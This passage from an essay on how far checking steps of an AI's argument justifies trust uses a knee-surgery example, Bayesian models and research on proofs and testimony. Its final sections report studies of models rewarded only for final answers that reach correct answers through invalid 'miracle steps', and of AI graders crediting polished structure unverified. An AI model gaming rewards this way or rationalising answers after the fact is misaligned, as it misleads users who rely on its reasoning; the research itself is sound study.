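The third column keeps the odds that the AI is careful at 1:1, however many checks succeed. The last column updates those odds after each successful check, and it assumes that the AI didn't choose which steps the patient would be able to check. (Bayesian research on argument has more detailed models of how a source's reliability affects the weight of its reasons.)

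The patient shouldn't expect checking to raise their confidence in the AI's argument on average. There is a 0.273 chance that at least one of the three checked steps is flawed, in which case the argument fails. Otherwise, the patient's confidence rises to 0.790. The average over both outcomes is 0.727 × 0.790, or 0.574, the same as before checking. Checking is still useful because it separates the arguments that deserve more confidence from those that deserve none. A failed check also lowers the chance that the AI is careful, from 50% to 13% if exactly one of the three steps is flawed.

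Most of the gain disappears if the checks are poor. A patient who reads only for plausibility, as in the earlier example, passes 95% of sound steps and 80% of flawed ones. Three passes then raise the chance that the whole argument is sound from 0.574 to only 0.605.

### When the sceptic is nearly right

Some of the steps in the knee patient's case were probably easy for the AI to get right. An AI that has the trial in front of it will usually copy 81% and 88% correctly, and subtracting 81 from 88 is easy. So suppose that each of the three checkable steps has a 0.99 chance of being sound whether the AI is careful or careless, while the other three have the same chances as before.

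Before any checks, the chance that all six steps are sound is 0.99³ × 0.727, or 0.705. Three successful checks raise it to 0.727. For the same effort as before, the patient gains two percentage points instead of 22.

Both benefits of checking are smaller here. The three steps were already 97% likely to be sound, so checking them does very little to reduce how much the patient has to trust the AI. A careless AI gets easy steps right as often as a careful one, so the patient learns nothing about which kind this is, and the odds that it is careful stay at 1:1. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the steps the patient can't check.

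Here the sceptic's conclusion is almost right, but the reason for it is wrong. The checks add little because they cover the steps least likely to be wrong, not because the patient still needs testimony. If the patient had been able to confirm only that the trial's patients were similar, and had relied on the AI for the quotation and the sum, that one check could have added more than these three.

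A real AI is likely to fall somewhere in between. A careless AI probably misquotes trials a little more often than a careful one, so a correct quotation is some evidence of care. But when a listener checks a page of figures and finds them all correct, their confidence may rise by much more than two points.

### When the argument fails but the conclusion is true

The numbers so far give the chance that the argument is sound, but the patient wants to know whether to have the operation. The AI could be right to advise against it even if its argument fails. For example, the trial's patients might differ from this one in some important way, and the operation might still not help this knee.

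Ord and colleagues have a formula that separates the two questions. They were concerned with scientific reports on unlikely catastrophes, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the event and A is the claim that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The probability a report gives for an event assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

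Suppose the AI's advice to the knee patient is certain to be right if all six steps are sound, and has a 50% chance of being right if they are not. Before the checks, the chance that the advice is right is 0.574 + 0.426 × 0.5, or 0.787. After three successful checks in the original model, it is 0.790 + 0.210 × 0.5, or 0.895. The patient's confidence in the advice has risen by 11 points, half as much as their confidence in the argument. If the advice had a 90% chance of being right even when the argument failed, the gain would be only about two points. Checking an argument adds least to a listener's confidence in its conclusion when the conclusion is likely to be true even if the argument fails.

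Mathematicians have often believed true theorems because of bad proofs. Greiffenhagen mentions Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, the claim that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kempe's proof was wrong, but the conjecture is true and now has a computer-checked proof. Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) follows several proofs that mathematicians accepted, found to be flawed and then corrected. This seems to be the usual pattern. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern concludes that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than proofs of false ones, but admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

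It is also too generous to the AI to assume that the advice is certainly right when all six steps are sound, since an unstated fact could still undermine the advice. In an example from Peirce, a man recovers from cholera the morning after a doctor bleeds him. That is some evidence for bleeding, until we learn that sudden recoveries are common and that the doctor knew of a hundred other trials and kept quiet about the results.

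### Long proofs that mathematicians believe anyway

Mathematicians are almost certain of many theorems whose proofs, written out in full, have thousands of steps. But if every extra step makes an argument more likely to fail, nobody should believe such a long one. The problem goes back to David Hume, who pointed out that the risk of error builds up through a chain of reasoning. Mathematics is the hardest case because its proofs are so long. In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) assume an error rate of one in a thousand per step. A proof with n steps is then free of errors with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below a half at 693 steps (they put the threshold at about 700). Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for a single simple calculation, so the rate isn't especially pessimistic.

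Part of the answer may be that these proofs aren't simple chains. In an earlier version of the paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo compare one chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps that reach the same conclusion. With an error rate of ε per step, the single chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ. The pair fails only if both chains fail, which has probability (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)². With 700 steps in total and an error rate of one in a thousand, using two chains instead of one reduces the chance of failure from about 50% to 9%. With 20 steps, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.01%.

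The same change would help the knee patient, but less than the formula for independent lines implies, because both lines would come from the same AI. Suppose its six steps formed two separate lines of three, either of which was enough to support the conclusion. The formula gives a 0.925 chance that at least one line is sound. But if the AI is careless, both lines are weak, and allowing for this lowers the chance to 0.879, which is still far better than the 0.574 for six linked steps. A patient who could verify all of one line would no longer need the AI's word for the other.

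Viteri and DeDeo think real proofs have many more than two lines of argument. They studied 48 proofs written in Coq, a system that makes authors spell out every step so a computer can check it, and five works written for human readers, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They mapped each as a network, with an arrow from each claim to the later claims that use it. Most claims in the Coq networks rest on only a few others, but some support hundreds of times as many later claims as the average. As a result, there are usually many routes from one part of a proof to another.

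In their model, a reader can also reason backwards, becoming more confident in a claim because it leads to results they already trust. For example, Whitehead and Russell's proof that 1 + 1 = 2 gave readers a reason to trust its axioms, though it can't have removed many doubts about addition. Readers do this backward reasoning themselves when deciding whether to believe a proof, since the proof contains only forward steps.

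In the simulation, the reader starts slightly inclined to believe each claim in the proof, then revisits each one about ten times. On each visit, the reader looks at the claims that this one rests on and the claims that rest on it. If most of them conflict with the reader's current opinion of the claim, the reader changes that opinion. If most of them fit it, the reader usually keeps it but sometimes changes it by mistake.

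More connections make mistakes much rarer. With an error rate of one in a hundred, each extra neighbour in agreement multiplies the odds against a mistake by 99. The reader makes this mistake once in a hundred visits when the agreeing neighbours outnumber the disagreeing ones by one, about once in 10,000 when the margin is two, and about once in a million when it is three.

At high error rates, doubts about individual claims prevent the reader from forming a firm opinion of the proof. Once the error rate falls to roughly one in ten, confidence spreads quickly through the network. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden physical changes in materials such as magnets. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the simulated reader's belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for most of the proofs. It was 0.996 for the proof that the real numbers are uncountable,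 which has 14,574 claims in its network, although a simple chain of that length would be practically certain to contain an error.

### Why the network doesn't rescue the AI's argument

Viteri and DeDeo describe how people become certain of a proof, and they say they are not showing that people should be. A proof with a fatal error could still have many sensible-looking consequences, and the same process would make mathematicians certain of it. To find out whether false proofs have this effect less often, researchers would need a collection of invalid proofs for comparison, which Viteri and DeDeo didn't have.

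The model also lets linked premises support a conclusion more strongly than logic allows. Suppose a conclusion follows only if two premises are both true. In the model, believing one premise makes the reader more inclined to accept the conclusion, even if the reader thinks the other is false. People may read this way, but the model is treating linked support as if it were convergent. Some of the simulated reader's certainty therefore comes from a mistake that P1 was meant to prevent.

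The simulated reader also discovers no new facts. A slight initial lean towards belief turns into near-certainty because the claims agree with one another. Disbelief can spread in the same way. Too much trust in backward reasoning can also lower the reader's final confidence, an effect Viteri and DeDeo call the abductive paradox. If the reader of the four-colour proof trusts forward steps 90% of the time, raising their trust in backward steps from 99% to 99.99% brings their final confidence below 90%. Such a reader gives so much weight to any doubt about the conclusion that the axioms can't overcome it.

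The more basic problem for the knee patient is that the AI's argument has six steps and few cross-connections, and Viteri and DeDeo's model shows no phase transition for chains or simple branching trees. They suggest that everyday arguments might gain certainty as proofs do if people expanded them far enough. But Spinoza's *Ethics*, the one philosophical work in their earlier version, ended at 0.906, lower than any of the mathematical texts, even though Spinoza laid it out like a geometry book.

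An AI could easily expand its answer into dozens of claims that fit together. The answer would then look more like one of Viteri and DeDeo's networks, but a fluent writer can make claims fit together whether or not they are true. If the claims all depend on the same reading of the trial, their agreement is no evidence that the reading is correct.

Other explanations have been given for why mathematicians trust long proofs. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, looks at the practices that keep informal proofs reliable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Viteri and DeDeo quote, thinks a proof leads mathematicians to a new point of view from which the theorem seems obvious, after which they no longer depend on the individual steps. Both explanations depend on expertise. An outsider who can follow a few lines of a proof hasn't learned to see the theorem this way.

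Mathematicians also distinguish between local errors, which a specialist can repair without changing the rest of the proof, and global errors, which invalidate it. Viteri and DeDeo expect local errors mostly inside tightly connected groups of claims, where other routes can make up for a bad step, and global errors at bottlenecks, where one group of claims depends on another through a single connection. The fifth step of the knee argument, that the trial's patients resembled this one, is a bottleneck. If the researchers chose a slightly unsuitable statistical model, a statistician could reanalyse the data and would probably get a similar answer. But no reanalysis would make the results apply to this knee if the trial's patients differed from this one in a way that matters, and surgeons still disagree about whether they did.

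## Does the belief rest on the reasons or on the speaker?

After three checks, the knee patient knows something about the operation and something about the AI. The model of careful and careless AIs combines the two to show how confident the patient should be, but it doesn't show what the belief rests on. Some writers hold that a listener who knows the argument can ignore who made it, while others think a listener who has found an authority should stop weighing arguments.

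### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the essayist and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Their listener, Arthur, has only their word, and gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur confirms the references. If Arthur knows enough to follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a slight advantage.

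This is a case of screening off, where one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant. Suppose that a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and that the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time it is running and at no other time. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put the chance at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Yudkowsky draws a similar diagram for arguments and experts:

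Truth → Argument goodness → Expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and good arguments tend to convince experts. A listener who knows only what an expert believes can infer that there is probably a good argument, and so that the claim is probably true. A listener who already knows how good the argument is learns nothing more from the expert's opinion:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

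The equation holds only if the expert's opinion rests entirely on the argument the listener has heard. In a comment under the post, the economist Robin Hanson replied that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Some of the rest may be hard to put into words. A surgeon who has seen hundreds of worn knees might sense that a patient's knee won't improve but be unable to explain why. The patient would then learn something from the surgeon's opinion that isn't in the stated argument.

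Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in the post that experts may judge a step by intuitions that take decades to acquire, and that they are more likely to know of any evidence on the other side. He agreed with Hanson, but thought that people usually give authority too much weight when they can evaluate part of an argument. In 2024 another commenter claimed that large parts of the public give it too little. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who evaluates only part of it may miss that flaw. Popular cranks are also good at sounding right to people who overrate their own understanding. Neither side offered data. The knee patient could make either mistake, by ignoring the figures in the paper or by thinking that they settle the matter.

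The earlier model shows how far partial checking makes the patient's belief independent of the speaker. Suppose the patient learns for certain whether the AI is careful, with a 0.98 chance of getting each step right, or careless, with a 0.80 chance.

| Steps checked and found sound | Chance that all six steps are sound, careful AI | The same chance, careless AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.262 | 62 points |
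| 3 | 0.941 | 0.512 | 43 points |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.800 | 18 points |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After three checks, more than two thirds of the original difference remains, so the patient still has good reason to ask how reliable the AI is. The difference disappears only when the patient has checked everything. Even then, a careful AI would be better to listen to, because it is less likely to have left out a fact that undermines the conclusion.

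### When the speaker's word replaces the listener's reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, defends preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace a listener's own reasons. The listener still has those reasons but no longer uses them to decide what to believe. On this view, a knee patient who has found a good enough AI should set the three checks aside.

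Her best argument is about track records. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, a patient alone would get 60% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the AI will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A patient who always follows the AI will be right 90% of the time. A patient who gives some weight to their own opinion, by siding with it in a random half of the disagreements, will be right only 75% of the time.

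The calculation is a good reason not to overrule a better judge on a hunch, but it doesn't justify ignoring one's own evidence. The AI has a 93% chance of being right when the patient agrees with it and an 86% chance when the patient disagrees. A patient who considers both opinions will still follow the AI every time, as Zagzebski recommends, but will also know when a second opinion would be worth paying for.

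The argument also rests on the patient being a worse judge of the whole question than the AI, but the patient checks only single steps. Zagzebski's test for deferring is whether I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out myself. By that test, the patient should clearly defer on whether the trial's analysis was sound. But a patient who has the paper open and reads 78% where the AI wrote 88% would be foolish to accept the AI's figure on the grounds that it knows more medicine.

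Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons can't recognise when an authority says something outrageous. If the AI recommended amputating the leg to treat a torn meniscus, any sane patient would refuse because of their own beliefs about legs. A defender of preemption can answer that those beliefs still count as reasons to doubt that the AI is an authority. That seems right, but then the patient has to keep weighing their own reasons about knees to know whether to set them aside. Lackey would have laypeople treat experts as advisers, who help them to judge for themselves. This works well for the steps the patient can check, but a patient who takes advice on the choice of regression model is just deferring.

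Katherine Dormandy objects that Zagzebski's view requires listeners to leave good reasons unused, and a good reason that a person has but doesn't use does nothing to make the belief better justified. She proposes "proper basing", in which people base a belief both on the authority's word and on whichever of their own reasons they can use competently. The knee patient would rely on the paper for the figures and on the AI for the analysis. This seems the best of these proposals for a partially checkable argument, but it depends on patients knowing which reasons they can use competently, and people are often wrong about that.

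### How content and source combine

If a belief can rest on both the argument and the speaker, it isn't obvious how much each contributes. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, answer with a Bayesian model, building on Hahn's earlier work with Mike Oaksford. Let H be the claim, E a report of evidence for it, and R the possibility that the source is reliable. Then

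P(E | H) = P(E | H, R) × P(R) + P(E | H, not R) × P(not R),

and the same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the chance of the report if the claim is false. Dividing one result by the other gives the report's likelihood ratio. Because the formula multiplies the strength of the content by the reliability of the source, the effect of better evidence depends on who reports it.

Suppose the source has a 60% chance of being reliable. A reliable source would report this evidence 99% of the time if the claim were true and 1% of the time if it were false. An unreliable one would report it half the time either way. The report is then 79.4% likely if the claim is true and 20.6% likely if it is false, a ratio of about 3.9. It raises the claim's probability from 50% to 79%, whereas the same report from a fully reliable source would raise it to 99%. Stronger evidence would add little, because even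 a report that would prove the claim if the source were reliable raises the probability only to 80%.

There is therefore a limit to how much an AI can justify a patient's belief by citing more impressive trials that the patient can't look up. Once the patient has found the paper, the limit no longer applies to its figures, because the patient isn't relying on the AI's report of them. It still applies to the other steps in the argument.

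Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine content and source in this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Dave cites either one experiment or fifty, which he read about in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. More experiments and a better source each raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than their separate effects would predict.

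In their other experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their belief that a drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading a message from either an independent consumer watchdog or a spam email. The strongest version of the message gave the drink's glucose content and test results for a new ingredient, Z-156. A weaker version quoted praise from sportspeople, and the weakest described tingling bubbles. The source made a significant difference only to the version quoting sportspeople. Hahn and colleagues point out that this fits their model, in which a better source can add more or less to a weak argument than to a strong one, depending on how convincing the argument already is. The experiment is a mild test of the model because either pattern would fit, and with 20 students in each group it could easily have missed a real difference.

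The source should still have mattered for the strongest message, though it no longer seemed to. The result may look like screening off because the argument was good, but the students couldn't check anything about Z-156 and had only the sender's word for the test results. A spam email should therefore have persuaded them much less than a message from a watchdog.

People also judge a speaker's reliability by what the speaker claims. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate speakers' reliability before and after hearing them make a claim. An expected claim, such as that drinking a lot is good for a cough, raised the rating by about half a point out of ten. An unexpected one, such as that valium is among the best remedies, lowered it by about 1.1 points. A repeat of the study with 79 other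 people found the same rise for expected claims, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive. So an AI can gain some trust just by telling users what they already think. A patient who was dreading an operation may find the AI more reliable because it advised against surgery, and then believe the advice partly because the AI seems reliable.

### A swap test for what a belief rests on

Many philosophers think that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes the belief or keeps it in place. Keith Lehrer offered the counterexample of a lawyer who believes that a client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds and understands a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion, yet admits that without the tarot reading, the argument would not overcome the strong feelings everyone has about the case. Lehrer thought that the argument gives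 the lawyer knowledge of the client's innocence, even though only the tarot reading keeps the belief in place. Many philosophers disagree with him. A patient who decided to follow the AI before checking anything, and then checked three steps out of diligence, is in a position similar to the lawyer's.

If basing depends on what keeps a belief in place, a rough test is to ask whether the patient would still believe that they should refuse the operation if one support changed. The same argument could have come from a known liar, or the same AI could have given only its conclusion.

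| If a liar gave the argument | If the AI gave only its conclusion | What the belief rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The patient still believes | The patient stops believing | The argument |
| The patient stops believing | The patient still believes | The AI's word |
| The patient stops believing | The patient stops believing | The two together |
| The patient still believes | The patient still believes | Either one alone, or something else |

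The first row describes a patient who believes for reasons and doesn't care who supplied them. That would be the best way to believe if the patient had checked every step, but a patient who has checked three steps and would accept the other three from a known liar is being careless. Like the students who believed the spam email, this patient has mistaken unsupported statements for evidence because they were part of an argument.

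The patient in the second row would have followed the AI with or without the three checks, so how well justified the belief is depends entirely on the AI's record with knee problems.

The patient's evidence fits the third row best. Suppose the patient will refuse the operation only if the advice has at least an 85% chance of being right. In the earlier model, that chance is 79% on the AI's word alone and 89.5% with its argument and three successful checks. If the same argument came from a liar whose three unchecked steps were each as likely to be false as true, all three would be sound only one time in eight, and the advice would have a 56% chance of being right. This assumes, as before, that the advice has an even chance of being right when the argument fails. So neither the checked steps nor the AI's word is enough alone. The chance falls by about 11 points without the argument and about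 33 without the trustworthy speaker, but the belief can't be divided into a quarter reasons and three quarters trust, because the value of the checks depends on how far the patient can trust the rest of the argument, as in Hahn's model.

The last row covers two different patients. One hates the idea of surgery and would have refused it whatever anyone said. Identifying this patient requires taking away the argument and the AI's word together to see whether the belief remains. The other has two grounds for the belief, each sufficient on its own, so the belief remains if either is taken away. This patient may have worked through the whole argument with a statistician and also have excellent evidence that the AI is right about knees.

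The test cannot distinguish between people who have the same two sufficient grounds for a belief but rely on different ones. One person may rely on the argument and would fall back on the AI's record only if the argument failed. Another may rely on the record and would consider the argument only if they stopped trusting the AI. Both would give the same answers. Asking how confident they would be without each ground helps only if losing one would make them less sure.

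Naming a liar as the source causes a further problem. Collins and colleagues also asked 99 people how convincing they found various claims, then told them who had made each one. A reliable speaker, such as a specialist nurse, raised the ratings by an estimated 1.8 points out of ten. An unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict, lowered them by 0.7, and by 1.7 in a repeat of the study. People seem to have treated a bad source's word as evidence for the opposite. A patient who gives up the belief after hearing that the argument came from a liar may do so because they suspect the liar wants them to miss a useful operation. A better test would name a source whose statements are unrelated to the truth.

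Nobody can run the test properly on a single patient, because the patient can't forget having heard the AI's argument. Psychologists compare groups instead. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave two groups the same communication, attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source, and measured opinions before, immediately afterwards and a month later. More recent experiments have varied whether readers think a text came from an AI. Such experiments can show how much a source matters on average, but a patient examining their own belief has to guess what they would have thought otherwise, and may guess wrong.

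### Arguments for listeners who don't trust the speaker

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and others have proposed that people argue largely because listeners don't fully trust them. Humans depend on what others tell them and can easily be misled, so they evaluate both the speaker and the claim, which Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. A speaker whose word isn't enough can offer reasons, and a listener can accept the conclusion because of them. If this is right, the purpose of an argument is to convince people without relying on their trust.

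The Fizz experiment gives this some support. Among students who read the spam email, the strongest message changed beliefs significantly more than the middle one. Among those who read the watchdog's report, it did not. So the better argument seems to have mattered more when readers had less reason to trust the source. But it worked without giving them anything they could verify. (Reasons also aren't the only way to convince a distrustful listener. In a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure, the checker learns that a statement is true and nothing about why.)

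Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes work by Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme on how readers deal with conflicting information. When readers aren't competent to evaluate the content, they judge the source instead. A distrustful listener who is given an argument may therefore still end up having to decide whether to trust the speaker.

The two findings are compatible if listeners can judge some steps of an argument by the reasons and others by the speaker. The patient can check the subtraction, and so can accept it from anybody. But the patient can't check the fifth step, that the trial's patients resembled this one, and has to consider who is speaking. Sperber's account then explains why the AI gives figures and sources, and Stadtler and Bromme's explains how the patient handles the steps that can't be checked. The danger is that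 listeners won't notice which steps they are taking on trust.

Kubsch gives an example in which a student asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A bad answer is that each bounce uses up some energy, which a student who knows that energy is conserved can reject. A worse one is that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, and so dissipates some of its kinetic energy. This is wrong because the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. The ball loses energy when it deforms against the floor. But a student who can't connect the answer with anything they know may accept it because it uses the right vocabulary. Kubsch thinks the student should leave the question open or take it to somebody who can check. That is good advice, but researchers haven't yet tested how well people follow it when an AI is confidently wrong.

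### What the source is when the speaker is a language model

Falling back on the source works only if the listener can find out something about it. A patient can ask about a surgeon's training and past results, and whether the surgeon gains from operating. Kubsch argues that a language model offers almost nothing of this kind. Its answer draws on more sources than it can list, and no person has staked a reputation on it. Readers still form an impression of the speaker from the text's fluency, confidence and technical vocabulary. But developers train these systems to produce text that people like, so a trustworthy manner is very weak evidence. Real citations supply some of the missing information, but in one check that Kubsch cites, a leading model without access to the literature made up 44.5% of the references in its research proposals.

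TsviBT (2025) goes further in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, arguing that there is nobody behind such text to trust. Two people could publish identical words after very different thinking, and readers would have good reason to care which one they were reading. They want an author who will lose credibility for being wrong, who can answer questions and who can say where a claim came from. If Bob and Carol each accuse Alice of dishonesty, for example, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. On this view, the author always matters, because the thinking that produced a text remains relevant even when readers have the text itself.

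That argument is persuasive about essays and personal accusations, but less so about the knee operation. The patient wants to know whether the operation works, and nobody's state of mind affects the figures in the Finnish paper. Once the patient has checked a step, it doesn't matter whether a mind produced it. To judge the unchecked steps, the patient needs to know how often this kind of text is right, which researchers can measure for a machine. The medical tests of language models described earlier are therefore evidence about how reliable a source is, even if no model has ever asserted anything.

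Such a track record applies to something more specific than AI in general, perhaps one version of a model answering one kind of question with one set of instructions. An update can make the record out of date even if the model's name and tone stay the same. Asking a second chatbot may not provide independent evidence, since both systems may have learned from the same web pages, just as Bob and Carol both relied on Eve.

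Language models also complicate the half of the swap test that removes the argument. A surgeon's opinion stays the same if they don't share their reasons, but a language model often gives better answers when it writes out its reasoning first. Asking it for the conclusion alone may therefore produce a different and less reliable answer. To keep the speaker the same, the tester has to let the AI write its argument and then hide it from the patient. More fundamentally, the argument in Yudkowsky's diagram leads to the expert's belief, while a language model may settle on an answer and then produce an argument that fits it. This doesn't weaken the argument if the patient can check every step. If the patient can't, the unchecked steps may be there because they lead to the advice, and the fact that the AI reached that advice adds little reason to believe them.

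### Remembering one's own checks

So far, this report has treated a checked step as one that the patient no longer takes on trust. Tyler Burge pointed out a problem with this that arises even in mathematics. Someone working through a long proof can't keep all of it in mind. By line 300, they are relying on memory for the result on line 12, and may no longer remember why it holds. If relying on anything beyond one's present reasoning turned a belief into mere trust, nobody could believe the conclusion of a long proof for the reasons it gives.

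Burge answers that memory preserves the earlier reasoning without becoming another premise. The proof doesn't need a line stating that the reader has a good memory. He thinks testimony can work the same way. A hearer can take over a speaker's belief along with the speaker's justification for it, without a separate argument that the speaker is reliable, provided that nothing counts against accepting the belief. On this view, trusting another person's check is much like trusting one's own check from an hour ago.

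The comparison undermines any sharp division between believing for reasons and believing on trust. The knee patient looked up the Finnish figures on Monday and is deciding on Friday. By then the patient may remember only that the numbers matched. It would be odd to conclude that the patient no longer has any reason of their own, since a person can hold a belief for reasons they aren't examining at that moment.

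Even so, the AI's checks may not be as good as the patient's. Memory and testimony can preserve a justification only if there was one to begin with. The patient did look at the paper, but the AI may never have compared the trial's patients with this one, and its sentence about them would read the same either way. Burge's permission to believe also lapses when there are reasons for doubt, and a patient who knows how often language models make medical mistakes has such reasons. People misremember too, and a good statistician's report may be safer than a tired patient's memory of a calculation. So the two kinds of check differ mostly in how reliable they are and in what the patient can do about a doubt. A patient who doubts their memory of the Finnish figures can open the paper again, but one who doubts that the trial's patients were similar enough has no earlier check of their own to repeat.

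## Spot-checking: what a few good steps show about the rest

A person who checks three steps of an argument usually hopes to learn something about the others. In the six-step model, finding three sound steps made it more likely that the AI was careful, and therefore that the unchecked steps were sound too. This assumes that the checked steps are a fair sample of the argument. Choosing them at random makes the sample fair, but it can still easily miss a rare flaw.

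### Random checks and rare flaws

If one step in a 40-step argument is flawed, a listener who checks five steps at random and judges each correctly has a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of finding it. If eight steps are flawed, the chance of missing all of them is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, or about 0.306, so the listener finds at least one about 69% of the time.

| Flawed steps out of 40 | Chance that 5 checks find a flaw | Chance that 10 checks find a flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
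|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 21 |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 12 |

Spot checks are good at detecting general carelessness, but they usually miss a single fatal error. If only one step in a 40-step argument is flawed, the listener has to check 38 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. The contrast is greater in longer arguments. If a fifth of the steps in a 400-step argument are flawed, five checks will find a flaw about 67% of the time. If only one step is flawed, they will find it about 1% of the time.

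Suppose a listener thinks a 40-step argument is equally likely to have no flaws or eight. If five randomly chosen steps pass inspection, the probability that it has no flaws rises from 50% to 77%. If the alternative is a single flaw, the same five checks raise it only to 53%. Passing a spot check is therefore weaker evidence of a flawless argument when the AI makes few mistakes than when it makes many. An AI that makes one mistake in 40 steps will pass five random checks seven times out of eight, and in a linked argument one mistake can undermine the conclusion.

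Mathematical proofs are especially exposed to this. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong intermediate assertion can leave the rest of a proof locally valid but the whole unsound, with nothing visible on the surface. If step 12 is a false lemma, steps 13 to 40 may all follow correctly from it. A reader who only asks whether each step follows from the earlier ones will pass 39 of the 40. (Computer scientists can rewrite some proofs so that a single error spreads to many places, which changes the arithmetic.)

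These figures also assume perfect checks. The reader from the earlier example, who judges by plausibility, rejects only 20% of flawed steps. With five random checks, that reader has a 2.5% chance of catching the single flaw and a more than 20% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one sound step.

### Cheap steps and hard ones

Random sampling requires a listener who can check any step. The knee patient can check only the three easiest, and in the six-step model checking those may add as little as two percentage points.

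*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, gives some idea of which kinds of error are most common. The mathematicians who wrote its questions classified the models' errors. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common, and appeared in 40% of the responses from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Every other kind of error appeared in well under 20%. A reader without the training to follow the logic might still be able to confirm that a cited theorem exists, but that would only check for one of the rarer errors.

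Handing the checking to another AI doesn't remove this bias. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader, ProofGrader, and examines 50 solutions on which it differed from expert scores by two points or more. The grader marked too low about as often as too high. But when a proof used a polished framework, such as coordinates or a custom transformation, it tended to give credit for the overall structure and technical vocabulary without verifying the hard-to-check conditions that made the framework valid.

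A listener who can choose which step to check should therefore pick the hardest one they can judge reliably. In the six-step model, three sound steps raised the probability that the AI was careful from 50% to 65%. Suppose a careful AI gets a harder step right 90% of the time and a careless one 40%. Finding just that step sound would raise the probability from 50% to 69%.

### Training on answers that can be verified

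An AI's checkable work may also be better than the rest because developers could train the AI more effectively on that kind of work. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good outputs. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the final answer with a known one. Open-ended questions may have no known answer, so developers usually rely on a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which responses people prefer.

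Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method but different prompts and rewards. One copy, which a program rewarded for correct mathematical answers, scored 79.8% on a standard mathematics test. Another, trained on chat prompts with a reward model, scored 79.2%. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, the mathematics copy had a win rate of 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%. Someone who tested both only on mathematics would have thought them equally good and missed the large difference on open-ended requests.

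Some of the improvement carried over, since the untrained model's win rate was only 4.3%. AlpacaEval also measures which answer a judge prefers, not which is true, and commercial developers often combine the two kinds of reward. Still, the result counts against inferring the quality of unverifiable answers from that of verifiable ones, because a large difference in verifiable answers came with almost no difference in unverifiable ones. An AI's claim that a trial's patients resembled this patient is unverifiable, because no program can mark it right or wrong.

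Rewarding only final answers can also produce models that reach correct answers through invalid steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model trained on logic problems with a full reward for a correct answer in the right format and no reward for valid reasoning. Its rate of correct answers rose from 46% to 91%, but its reasoning often contained invalid steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics. The most serious fault it identifies is the "miracle step", where a model seems to recall the answer rather than derive it. The paper describes the link between miracle steps and memorisation as correlational, and says that easy or guessable problems may be part of the explanation.

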